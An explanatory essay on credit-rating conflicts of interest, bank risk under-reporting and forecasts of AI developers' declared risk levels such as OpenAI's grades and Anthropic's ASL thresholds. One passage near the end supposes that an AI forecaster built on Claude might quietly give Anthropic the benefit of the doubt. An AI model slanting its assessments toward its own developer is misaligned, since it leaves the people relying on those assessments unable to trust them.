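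A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to pay what it owes, and how much its lenders would then recover. S&P, one of the two largest agencies, uses a scale from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. Ratings of BBB− or higher are called investment grade, and lower ratings are called junk. Many pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and banks and insurers often have to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. A rating can therefore trigger consequences automatically, as an AI developer's declared risk level does.

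### Who pays for a rating

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that this business depended on stopping customers from sharing the ratings, and that the agencies switched to charging the issuer (the borrower) in the early 1970s, just as photocopying became cheap. Investors now read the ratings for free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

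Bond issuers want high ratings because these lower the interest they pay. The agencies have a reason to resist inflating them, since investors will ignore an agency with a poor record and issuers will then stop paying it. But a bond may not come due for ten or twenty years, so an agency can collect fees for a long time before anyone discovers its mistakes.

An issuer that can choose which ratings to publish may also shop for the best one. Suppose three agencies independently rate the same bond, and each is equally likely to get it right, rate it one notch too high or rate it one notch too low. If the issuer publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be too high in 19 cases out of 27 and too low in one, for an average error of two-thirds of a notch upward. With two agencies, the average error is 0.44 of a notch. Adding agencies makes the bias worse, even if all of them are honest.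 An AI developer could produce the same bias by commissioning several outside evaluations and publishing only the most reassuring one.

Issuers of ordinary US company bonds can't easily shop for ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all such bonds sold to the public, whether or not the issuer pays. Issuers of complex securities can shop more easily, because they can prevent an agency from rating a security by withholding the information it needs.

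### How top-rated mortgage securities failed

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into bonds and then bundled many of these bonds into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO has layers, or tranches, and each one loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything. Suppose a CDO holds two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and a junior tranche absorbs the first default. The senior tranche then loses money only if both bonds default, which has a 1% chance if the two are independent but a 10% chance if they always default together. The senior tranche's rating therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how often borrowers default at the same time. Many did when house prices fell across the United States.

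The federal commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. By October 2008, Citigroup had written down $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion because of losses on mortgage-related CDOs.

An honest agency with a bad model could have made such mistakes. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) therefore compares the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. The paper's 2009 draft reports that the agency adjusted the model's result upward in 84% of cases. On average, the share of a CDO that the agency rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, the model implied an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency raised it to 69.4%. The fifth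 that did best had an AAA share of about 85% and received almost no adjustment.

The agency later downgraded the CDOs that had received the largest adjustments more than the others. If the adjustments had reflected good judgment about things the model left out, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the rest. Neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. Griffin and Tang also found that until the end of March 2007, over 90% of the AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. They estimated that AAA tranches would have earned BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards.

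The banks that designed CDOs could run the rating agencies' software before requesting a rating, so they often knew the likely result and could change a deal that would fall short. An AI developer that can practice on an outside evaluator's test has a similar advantage.

Investors paid more for CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P, but *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one. Agencies also raised their ratings when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. Two ratings are much weaker evidence than they seem if one agency raises its rating to match the other's.

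In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. It acknowledged that concern for its business with issuers had affected its decisions about updating a rating model, but did not admit breaking the law. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million to the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged using a more lenient standard than its published one for some top-rated securities, which is close to what Griffin and Tang had found by comparing ratings with standards. The payment equaled about 38% of Moody's 2007 revenue and came roughly a decade after the ratings.

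### A challenger that investors pay

Egan-Jones, a small agency, began by selling its ratings to investors who wanted early warning of trouble, so it had less reason than its larger rivals to please issuers. The economist Han Xia studied how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014) summarizes the study, which used about 12,000 observations of 588 firms from 1999 to 2011.

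Xia estimated each firm's chance of default with a standard model based on the firm's debts and the value and volatility of its shares. After Egan-Jones began to cover a firm, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in this estimate. Investors also reacted more strongly when S&P lowered a rating, which suggests its downgrades had become more informative.

Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover and may have begun covering them just as their risks became easier to see, so the timing alone does not prove that its coverage caused the change. Xia used three further tests to address this, and found that S&P seemed to respond only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. If S&P had just been copying useful information, it should have responded to higher ratings as well. It may instead have feared damage to its reputation if a firm defaulted after a rival's public warning.

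Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demanded higher interest from companies whose issuer-paid rating was more favorable than their investor-paid one. Some of these companies borrowed from banks and other well-informed lenders instead of selling bonds to the public.

A challenger can be useful even if it is less accurate than the agency it challenges. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once. Xia's results suggest that Egan-Jones's warnings could still improve S&P's ratings, perhaps because S&P had to be ready to defend any rating higher than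 Egan-Jones's.

Investors can also be biased, since those who already own a bond may not want it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from the rated company's own investors can counteract this.

### More agencies with the same customers

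Becker and Milbourn studied a different kind of challenger, Fitch, which charges issuers for ratings, as Moody's and S&P do. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how the two larger agencies responded to competition.

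The study covered 19,630 S&P ratings of companies from 1995 to 2006. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, S&P's ratings there rose by an average of 0.19 of a notch, equivalent to about one firm in five moving up a full notch. When each firm was compared only with itself over time, with adjustments for changes in its finances, the effect fell to about one firm in nine and was statistically weaker.

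The ratings also became worse at separating safe firms from risky ones. Junk-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. Companies' accounts predicted default as well as before, so default had not become harder to predict in general. Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that agencies protect their reputations for the future profits they bring, and that competition weakens this incentive by reducing those profits.

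*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and found no relation between that share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. This weakens Becker and Milbourn's evidence that competition inflates ratings, but neither study found that another issuer-paid agency made ratings stricter. This is a reason to care more about who pays an AI developer's outside evaluators than about how many there are.

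### Market prices before downgrades

Investors can also bet on a borrower's risk without rating it. In a credit default swap, one party pays a yearly fee and the other covers the loss if a named borrower defaults. Suppose protecting $10 million of debt costs $200,000 a year, or 2%, and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default. The price implies a default risk of about 3.3% a year (2 ÷ 0.6). The risk investors actually expect is usually lower, because sellers want to be paid extra for bearing the risk.

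Hull, Predescu and White (2004) compared more than 200,000 credit default swap quotes from 1998 to 2002 with announcements by Moody's and found that swap prices tended to rise before negative announcements. About 43% of downgrades came from the quarter of cases in which prices had recently risen the most, compared with the 25% expected if price changes were unrelated to downgrades. The signal was useful but incomplete, since more than half of downgrades came from the other three quarters. Using larger samples, Finnerty, Miller and Chen found in *The impact of credit rating announcements on credit default swap spreads* that the market also anticipated upgrades, though less well than downgrades.

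These studies show that traders were often faster than the agencies, but the traders did not necessarily cause the downgrades, because both may have reacted to the same news. Agencies also try not to change a rating and then soon reverse it, so they may wait on purpose. A fair comparison would have to count the times swap prices rose and no downgrade or default followed.

Mortgage securities had no such public price until January 2006, when a group of banks launched the ABX, a set of indexes based on the cost of insuring subprime mortgage bonds. The index for the lowest investment-grade tranches fell sharply in February 2007, about five months before Moody's and S&P announced mass downgrades. But the AAA index hardly moved until July, so traders were no quicker than the agencies to doubt the securities with the highest rating.

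### Who checks the challenger

In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US rating agencies, accused Egan-Jones of making false statements in its application to become an officially recognized rater of government and asset-backed securities, and of violating rules on record-keeping and conflicts of interest (*Egan-Jones Ratings Co. and Sean Egan Charged with Making Material Misrepresentations*, 2012). In a settlement that the SEC announced in January 2013, the firm and its founder accepted a bar of at least 18 months from rating these securities as a recognized agency. The SEC found that Egan-Jones had falsely claimed to have rated issuers of these securities since 1995.

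The case concerned the firm's claims about its experience and its internal controls, so it does not undermine Xia's results for company ratings. But it shows that a firm can be a useful critic and still mislead people about its qualifications. In a 2022 order, the SEC again found that Egan-Jones had failed to manage conflicts of interest properly.

The firm has since grown quickly by rating private credit, loans that investment funds and similar lenders make outside the public bond market. Bloomberg's *A New Ratings Game* (2025) reported that the firm rated more than 3,000 of these investments in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or roughly three a week each. Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported that SEC attorneys were looking into whether the firm's executives had put improper commercial pressure on its ratings.

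A rating agency may not rate a client that provides 10% or more of its yearly revenue. According to Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026), the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption in March 2026 after one client asked for an unusually large number of ratings. In August the SEC also declined to let the firm back into the two categories it had lost. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to be able to address that decision. A similar limit on income from one client would be hard to apply to AI evaluators, because only a few companies build the most capable models.

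### Opening the data to rivals

After the mortgage failures, the SEC tried to make it possible for rival agencies to check ratings of complex securities. An amendment to its Rule 17g-5, which took effect in June 2010, works in three steps:

- The agency that an issuer has hired keeps a list of the deals it is rating, which other recognized agencies can see.
- The bank arranging the deal puts everything it gives the hired agency on a protected website at the same time.
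- Other agencies can read the material if they promise to use it only for ratings. An agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them.

The SEC hoped that rival agencies would publish unsolicited ratings and so expose a hired agency that was too generous. They published few if any in the rule's first years. Rating a complex security takes weeks of skilled work, and an unsolicited rating earns no fee. Rivals often had little time before the sale, and they could not question the arranging bank as freely as the hired agency could. They also hoped to win work from the same banks later, and a harsh rating could hurt their chances.

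Unsolicited ratings can also have drawbacks. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013) presents a theoretical model in which they let an agency charge issuers more, because issuers know that refusing to pay may bring an unfavorable rating. In the model, low unsolicited ratings also help the agency show that it is willing to be strict, and under some conditions they lead to stricter standards overall. A forecasting company that sold services to AI developers while publishing free estimates of their risks would have the same mixed motives.

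### When the United States disputed its rating

On August 5, 2011, S&P told the US Treasury that it was about to lower the country's rating from AAA to AA+. The Treasury checked S&P's draft and found that it overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion over ten years. Congress had just agreed on spending cuts and had calculated the savings using one spending forecast. S&P had subtracted those savings from a different forecast, in which spending grew faster.

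S&P corrected the figure, which lowered its projection of government debt in 2021 from 93% of the economy to 85%, but still announced the downgrade that evening. It said the correction made little difference over the three to five years that mattered most for the rating, and that political conflict over the budget was a large part of its reasoning. Treasury officials replied that S&P had changed its argument to keep its conclusion.

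The Treasury could prove the error because it had seen the draft and both sides were using public budget forecasts, but nobody could prove that AA+ was wrong. AAA and AA+ both imply a very small chance of default, and the country has not defaulted since. Interest rates on US government bonds fell in the following days, but investors often buy these bonds when they are frightened, so the fall does not show that they rejected the downgrade. Other agencies disagreed about the timing. Egan-Jones had made the same cut three weeks earlier, Fitch followed in 2023 and Moody's in 2025.

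S&P later argued that the Justice Department had sued it over mortgage ratings in retaliation for the downgrade, but withdrew the allegation in the 2015 settlement. An outside panel that assesses an AI developer should expect similar disputes. Letting the developer check a draft for factual errors would help, as long as the panel still makes the final decision.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

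Large banks resemble AI developers more than borrowers do, because they estimate their own risk and the estimate determines how strictly regulators treat them. The usual measure of risk for the securities a bank trades is value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100.

Under the international Basel rules in force during the years researchers have studied most closely, a bank multiplied this figure by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure. It then had to hold at least three times the result in capital, the money that absorbs losses. A bank with a one-day figure of $50 million would need about $474 million. If it reported $40 million instead, it would need about $379 million.

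Regulators check the estimates by backtesting, or counting the days when losses exceeded the bank's figure. Up to four breaches in a year put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier rises from three in the green zone to four in the red.

Suppose the bank in the example understates its risk by 20% and its daily results follow a normal distribution. Its losses will then exceed the reported figure on about 3.1% of days instead of 1%, or roughly eight times a year, and it will have only about a 10% chance of staying in the green zone. An honest bank has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. By the logarithmic score, about 200 trading days would be enough for the record to favor the true 3.1% rate over the reported 1% by 20 to 1. Evidence that strong took 245 years in the earlier example of a yearly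 catastrophe, because each year there provided only about as much evidence as a trading day does here.

The penalty is weaker than the test. With eight breaches, the multiplier rises to 3.75, and the bank that reported $40 million has to hold $474 million, the same as if it had reported honestly from the start. Until then it has held $95 million less capital, at a time when capital may have been especially hard to raise. It also faces closer supervision, but a bank in difficulty may still think the delay is worth it.

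Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks behave this way, using 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should average 0.63 breaches. The actual average was slightly lower, at 0.54, but it varied widely over time. Banks averaged 0.09 breaches a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that.

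Markets were unusually volatile during the crisis, so breaches could have risen even if no bank was hiding risk. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a larger value-at-risk, so its losses should still exceed that figure only one day in 100. The extra breaches suggest that weak banks were underreporting their risk.

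The explanation could still be innocent if the banks that lost equity happened to have the worst models. To test this, the researchers compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, whereas a bank that has just crossed the line has already incurred part of the penalty and has less to lose. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below it, and there is no obvious reason for the quality of their models to differ so much at that point. The link between low equity and breaches was also stronger when the whole banking system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

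Banks can influence the backtest as well as the risk estimate it checks. Many have compared their value-at-risk with a daily profit figure that includes fees and commissions, which makes trading losses look smaller, so fewer of them exceed the estimate. An AI developer that scored its own forecasts could similarly choose a lenient way to measure the result.

Risk estimates for loans are harder to check because borrowers default much less often than trading desks lose money. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used German data on individual loans to study what happened when regulators let banks set capital according to their own models. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those that gained more from doing so underreported it more. In an earlier version of the paper, the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual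 rates. Large banks gained from the new rules at the expense of smaller ones.

When several banks lend to the same company, regulators can compare the banks' estimates of its default risk and find some suspicious ones before any borrower defaults. The estimates should be similar because the company has only one true chance of default. Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared estimates for large shared loans in the United States and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risks for the same borrower. Such comparisons can show which banks are consistently the most optimistic, but they can't reveal an error that every bank makes.

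### What made correction possible

Challengers had plenty of evidence for judging the credit risk of ordinary companies. About 1% of the firms in Becker and Milbourn's data defaulted within three years, which comes to nearly 190 defaults over 18,000 observations. Several agencies rated the same firms, the firms published their accounts, and share prices provided new evidence every day. Egan-Jones could sell subscriptions by spotting trouble early, and traders in credit default swaps could profit from it directly. CDOs had shorter records and private data, and for years there was no easy way to make money by doubting their ratings. Even after Rule 17g-5 gave rivals access to the data, they had no one to pay them for the work.

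Claims about AI models currently look more like CDO ratings than company ratings, because the developer holds the most important test results and catastrophes are too rare to score. Test results could supply outcomes frequent enough to score. Suppose each developer had to estimate in advance how its model would do on 100 hidden tasks, and two outside teams with suitable access made their own estimates. A developer whose estimates were repeatedly too low would stand out within a few releases, much as a bank does when its losses exceed its own estimates too often.

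The outside teams would also need funding, ideally from an organization that loses money or faces public anger when a declared risk level is too low, such as an insurer or a government. If developers paid, a regulator or another independent body could choose the teams, so that no developer could choose the most lenient one.

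## How forecasters have done on developers' declared levels

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to a general audience, asked people to predict how far AI would advance in a year. Four of the questions were about OpenAI, which then graded its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas of risk, before accounting for safeguards. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a particular grade by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and that 421 people took part, though they could skip any question. Epoch AI, a research group, later analyzed the results with the organizers.

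| Area of risk | Grade in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) | None |

The mean score on the three settled questions is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Answering 100% that each grade would rise would have scored 0, the best possible score.

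Three questions are weak evidence, though. Suppose the medians had been exactly right, so that events with a 60% forecast really had a 60% chance. The expected mean would have been 0.226, and luck would typically have moved it by about 0.08 either way. By the logarithmic score, the outcomes favor someone who always says 50% by only 1.07 to 1. Even a well-calibrated panel whose answers were always 70% or 30% would need about 36 questions, or nine years at four questions a year, to show at odds of 20 to 1 that it did better than always answering 50%. The three outcomes were also closely related, since one company announced all of them in the same year and a single strong model can raise several grades at once.

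The respondents were not typical of the public. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The group's median for the biology question was only 30%, even though such a group might be expected to exaggerate the dangers.

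### Changed rules and a disputed answer

Before OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, it had reported Medium risk for autonomy with its model o3-mini and for cybersecurity with its research agent Deep Research, so the questions about those two risks had clear answers. Under the new framework, OpenAI stopped grading persuasion and said it would address that risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

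Nobody can score the persuasion forecasts now, because OpenAI revised its policy and removed the question. A "no" would have lowered the survey's mean score to 0.233, better than always saying 50%, and a "yes" would have raised it to 0.283, which is worse. The answer would therefore have determined whether the forecasters beat that baseline. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed the question for that reason, but any developer can make a forecast impossible to score by revising its own policy.

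The new framework still covered biology, but under a different definition. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that they would mark the question as ambiguous, but the final results count it as a "yes". Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025, seemed to meet the old standard for High. That standard required a model to give people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat, or to enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

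If the organizers had kept to their May decision, the survey's mean score would have been 0.14, and the forecasters would have looked fairly skilled. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the rulings and chose the scoring method, and mentions staying anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This was a sensible precaution, but whether the result was good or poor still depended on one person's reading of two frameworks. The organizers' May update gives the starting grades as Low for biology and Medium for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI gives the reverse. Epoch AI's version must be right, because otherwise the answer to the cybersecurity question would have been "yes" on the day it opened.

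The same biology question also appeared on forecasting platforms, where the forecasts were very different. In July 2025 the combined forecast of the nine people who had answered Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024) was 40%. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post written after the release of GPT-5 that August, quoted a forecast of 65%. In July 2026, half a year after the deadline, Metaculus showed 10% and had not resolved the question. These forecasters may have thought that OpenAI no longer published the kind of grade the question required. If the answer is "yes", as AI Digest's organizers ruled, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 and a 65% forecast scores 0.12. If the question is void, neither gets a score. Metaculus did record a "yes" for cybersecurity, with eight forecasters, and for autonomy, with six.

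Epoch AI concludes that the survey's respondents underestimated how much chatbots could help with biology. That is plausible as a reading of the level OpenAI declared, but less well supported as a claim about what the models could do. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It kept largely the same safeguards for GPT-5.2, according to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The Active Site trial had found no clear benefit for novices, though it used earlier models and could not rule out a substantial effect. A respondent who doubted that chatbots would help novices much may have been right about the models and still lost points, because OpenAI interpreted uncertain evidence in the strictest way.

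Another reason some respondents gave low numbers was that they expected AI companies to hide bad news. The survey also covered Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 was 62%, but the actual best was 82%. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found that many people thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would bring scrutiny. It suspects that the same belief lowered the biology forecast a little. The 30% median therefore reflected doubts about the company as well as the models. In this case the suspicion was too strong, at least for the results companies did publish.

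### Dates that came early

In June and July 2025, Metaculus opened a series of questions on when developers would first report reaching particular levels. Most had very few forecasters. *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) had one forecaster for its cybersecurity version and one for its biology and chemistry version. *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), about AI research, had two, and *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), about weapons, had three.

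Four of these dates can be set against later announcements.

| Developer and level | Forecasters | Forecast date | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | 1 | April 14, 2026 | By December 2025, if AI Digest's ruling is right |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | 1 | April 20, 2026 | By March 5, 2026 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | 1 | April 23, 2027 | September 1, 2026 |
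| Anthropic, AI research, Level 4 | 2 | August 14, 2027 | November 10, 2026, under a reworded threshold |

The March date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which calls GPT-5.4 Thinking the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had developed the approach for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, so the true date may be earlier. The safeguards alone do not prove that OpenAI considered the model to have the capability.

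All four declarations came between six weeks and nine months sooner than forecast. OpenAI declared Critical for cybersecurity about 14 months after the question opened, when the forecast had implied almost 22. Anthropic declared its research level after about 16 months, when the forecast had implied 25. Both waits were about two-thirds as long as predicted. That is a respectable result for questions with no past record to go by, but it is weak evidence of how well forecasters in general would do, because one question had a single forecaster and the other had two, possibly including the same person.

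The question in the series with the most forecasters was about self-improvement at OpenAI. The 42 people who answered it on Metaculus expected the High level in April 2029 and the Critical level in October 2032. Six people answered the AI-research version of Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), and they expected Google to report its first levels in February 2029. Only one person on Metaculus gave dates for Google's instrumental reasoning levels, and expected the first in June 2026.

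On AI research, the forecast for Anthropic was about a year and a half earlier than those for OpenAI and Google. One side of this comparison had two forecasters and the other had 42, so it is hard to rule out that the gap exists only because different people answered. It could also mean that forecasters thought Anthropic was ahead or more candid, or that its threshold was easier to reach.

### What counted as ASL-3

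In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Several questions on Manifold depended on what that statement meant. The people who wrote the questions also had to decide the answers, and they came to different conclusions.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz ran Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, which had 60 traders. An earlier version for 2024 had stood at 13%. Mowshowitz had promised to use personal judgment and give a lot of weight to Anthropic's statements, and resolved the question as "yes" on May 23. Some traders objected that they had been betting on what a model could do, while Anthropic had only announced how it would protect one. Someone replied that if a company has to use the ASL-3 precautions, the model is ASL-3. Both positions are reasonable, and the question's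 wording was compatible with either. The traders who argued also stood to gain, since the person who asked for a "yes" had just bet 2,750 units of play money on that side and the first objector had bet 50 on the other.

Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* had a stricter test, requiring Anthropic to make the claim "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". The market's creator planned to answer "yes" the next morning, but decided to wait after another user quoted Anthropic's disclaimer, because it was the kind of hedging the rules excluded.

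The price movements in that Manifold market make sense only as a forecast of wording. The price was 72%, with 27 traders, before Anthropic's announcement. It had fallen to 37% some months later, when *AI and Biological Risk* quoted it, even though Anthropic had by then put its first model under ASL-3 protections. At another point it was 89%, with 36 traders. Someone who didn't know the rules might have taken the fall from 72% to 37% as a sign that Anthropic's models were turning out to be safer than expected. For the same model, a trader who had said 72% would score 0.08 if the answer was "yes" and 0.52 if it was "no".

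A third person created two more questions. One required a clear disclosure by Anthropic that a model qualified for ASL-3. When a Manifold trader pointed to the May announcement, the creator called the matter "a bit dicey" and decided to wait. The other, Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, accepted disclosures from any credible research institution and included a six-month delay in case an older model turned out to qualify. For this question, the creator counted the May announcement provisionally, since Anthropic might still move the model back to ASL-2.

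Both questions ended around November 24, 2025. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and its system card stated that ASL-3 safeguards "were appropriate" because of the weapons tests. The questions' creator found Anthropic's system cards "fairly confusing" on whether models had qualified but thought this one clear enough, although the sentence was about safeguards rather than whether the model had qualified. The question on dates resolved to "Other" because the available answers only went up to the first quarter of 2025.

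The question writers seem to have acted in good faith. When they wrote their questions, Anthropic's policy defined ASL-3 as a property of a model, but it also let Anthropic activate the ASL-3 safeguards without deciding whether a model had that property. It would have been better to ask separately whether Anthropic would apply the safeguards and whether it would state that a model had crossed the threshold. Traders could then have given the first a high price and the second a low one, which seems to roughly match what they believed.

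### An AI system's forecast for Anthropic

By late 2026, some of the forecasts on declared levels came from AI. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a company usually builds such a forecaster by taking a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude and adding a program that guides it through a long research process, with prompts, tools and advice on when to hand parts of the job to other copies of the model. FutureSearch is one of the companies that sell this service.

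In *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, FutureSearch gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will do so before May 21, 2027. The answer is "yes" if Anthropic formally and publicly states that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds, or activates the safeguards that go with that threshold. FutureSearch made the forecast in November 2026, after Anthropic had declared its automated-research threshold met. FutureSearch did not count this declaration because the declaration concerned the company as a whole and named no model, and recent system cards still placed the models below the threshold.

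Most of the 78% comes from the second route. Anthropic's policy links the research threshold to measures such as close monitoring of internal development and stronger security research, and the company aimed to have comprehensive monitoring in place by January 1, 2027. FutureSearch also expected a new risk report around February, which would be a natural place to announce it. FutureSearch considered the other routes less likely because the newest model still made errors of scientific judgment that kept it below the higher weapons threshold and could not yet carry out new kinds of cyberattack on its own.

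The reasons for doubt are mostly about wording. Anthropic might start the new monitoring but call it a policy update, or say that it was "working toward" a goal, and the answer would then be "no". A company with public shareholders may be more careful about formal declarations, for fear of lawsuits. Anthropic might also rename its tiers, as it has before, or publish the risk report too late. FutureSearch also notes that Anthropic increasingly assesses AI research for the company as a whole rather than for each model, so it may never state that one model has crossed the line.

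Much of the remaining 22% is the chance that Anthropic does what was forecast but describes it in words that don't count. The forecast therefore shouldn't be read as a 78% chance that Claude will become more dangerous by May, or a 22% chance that it will be safe. It is a careful forecast of how Anthropic's legal and communications department will behave, and the explanation makes it more useful than a market price alone.

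### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasters have improved a great deal in general contests. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer's would appear by chance about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals.

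A second, more contentious comparison comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports that 17 AI entries rank above superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard for questions that a dataset can settle. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving since. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the criticism is fair, and the institute itself accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time. The Metaculus contest does not have this weakness, since its professionals answer new questions each season, and its result is similar.

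AI systems could cheaply provide regular forecasts of declared levels. A question that one volunteer answered on Metaculus could get weekly forecasts, with reasons, from several AI systems. These forecasts may not be independent, however. If a system built on Claude assesses Anthropic's risk level, Anthropic has trained the forecaster, and an outsider would find it hard to notice any tendency to give the company the benefit of the doubt. Using systems built on different companies' models would reduce this problem, but they would still mostly rely on the same system cards, as human forecasters do.

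### Slow to expect progress

The record on declared levels is short, but forecasters have made many other predictions about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of these four an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. AI reached gold standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

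The participants were too optimistic about some technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than actually happened. Across all the short-term questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's answers was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a formula that continued the existing trend. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's views on the dangers of the coming century, so an organizer can't use it to decide whose warnings to believe.

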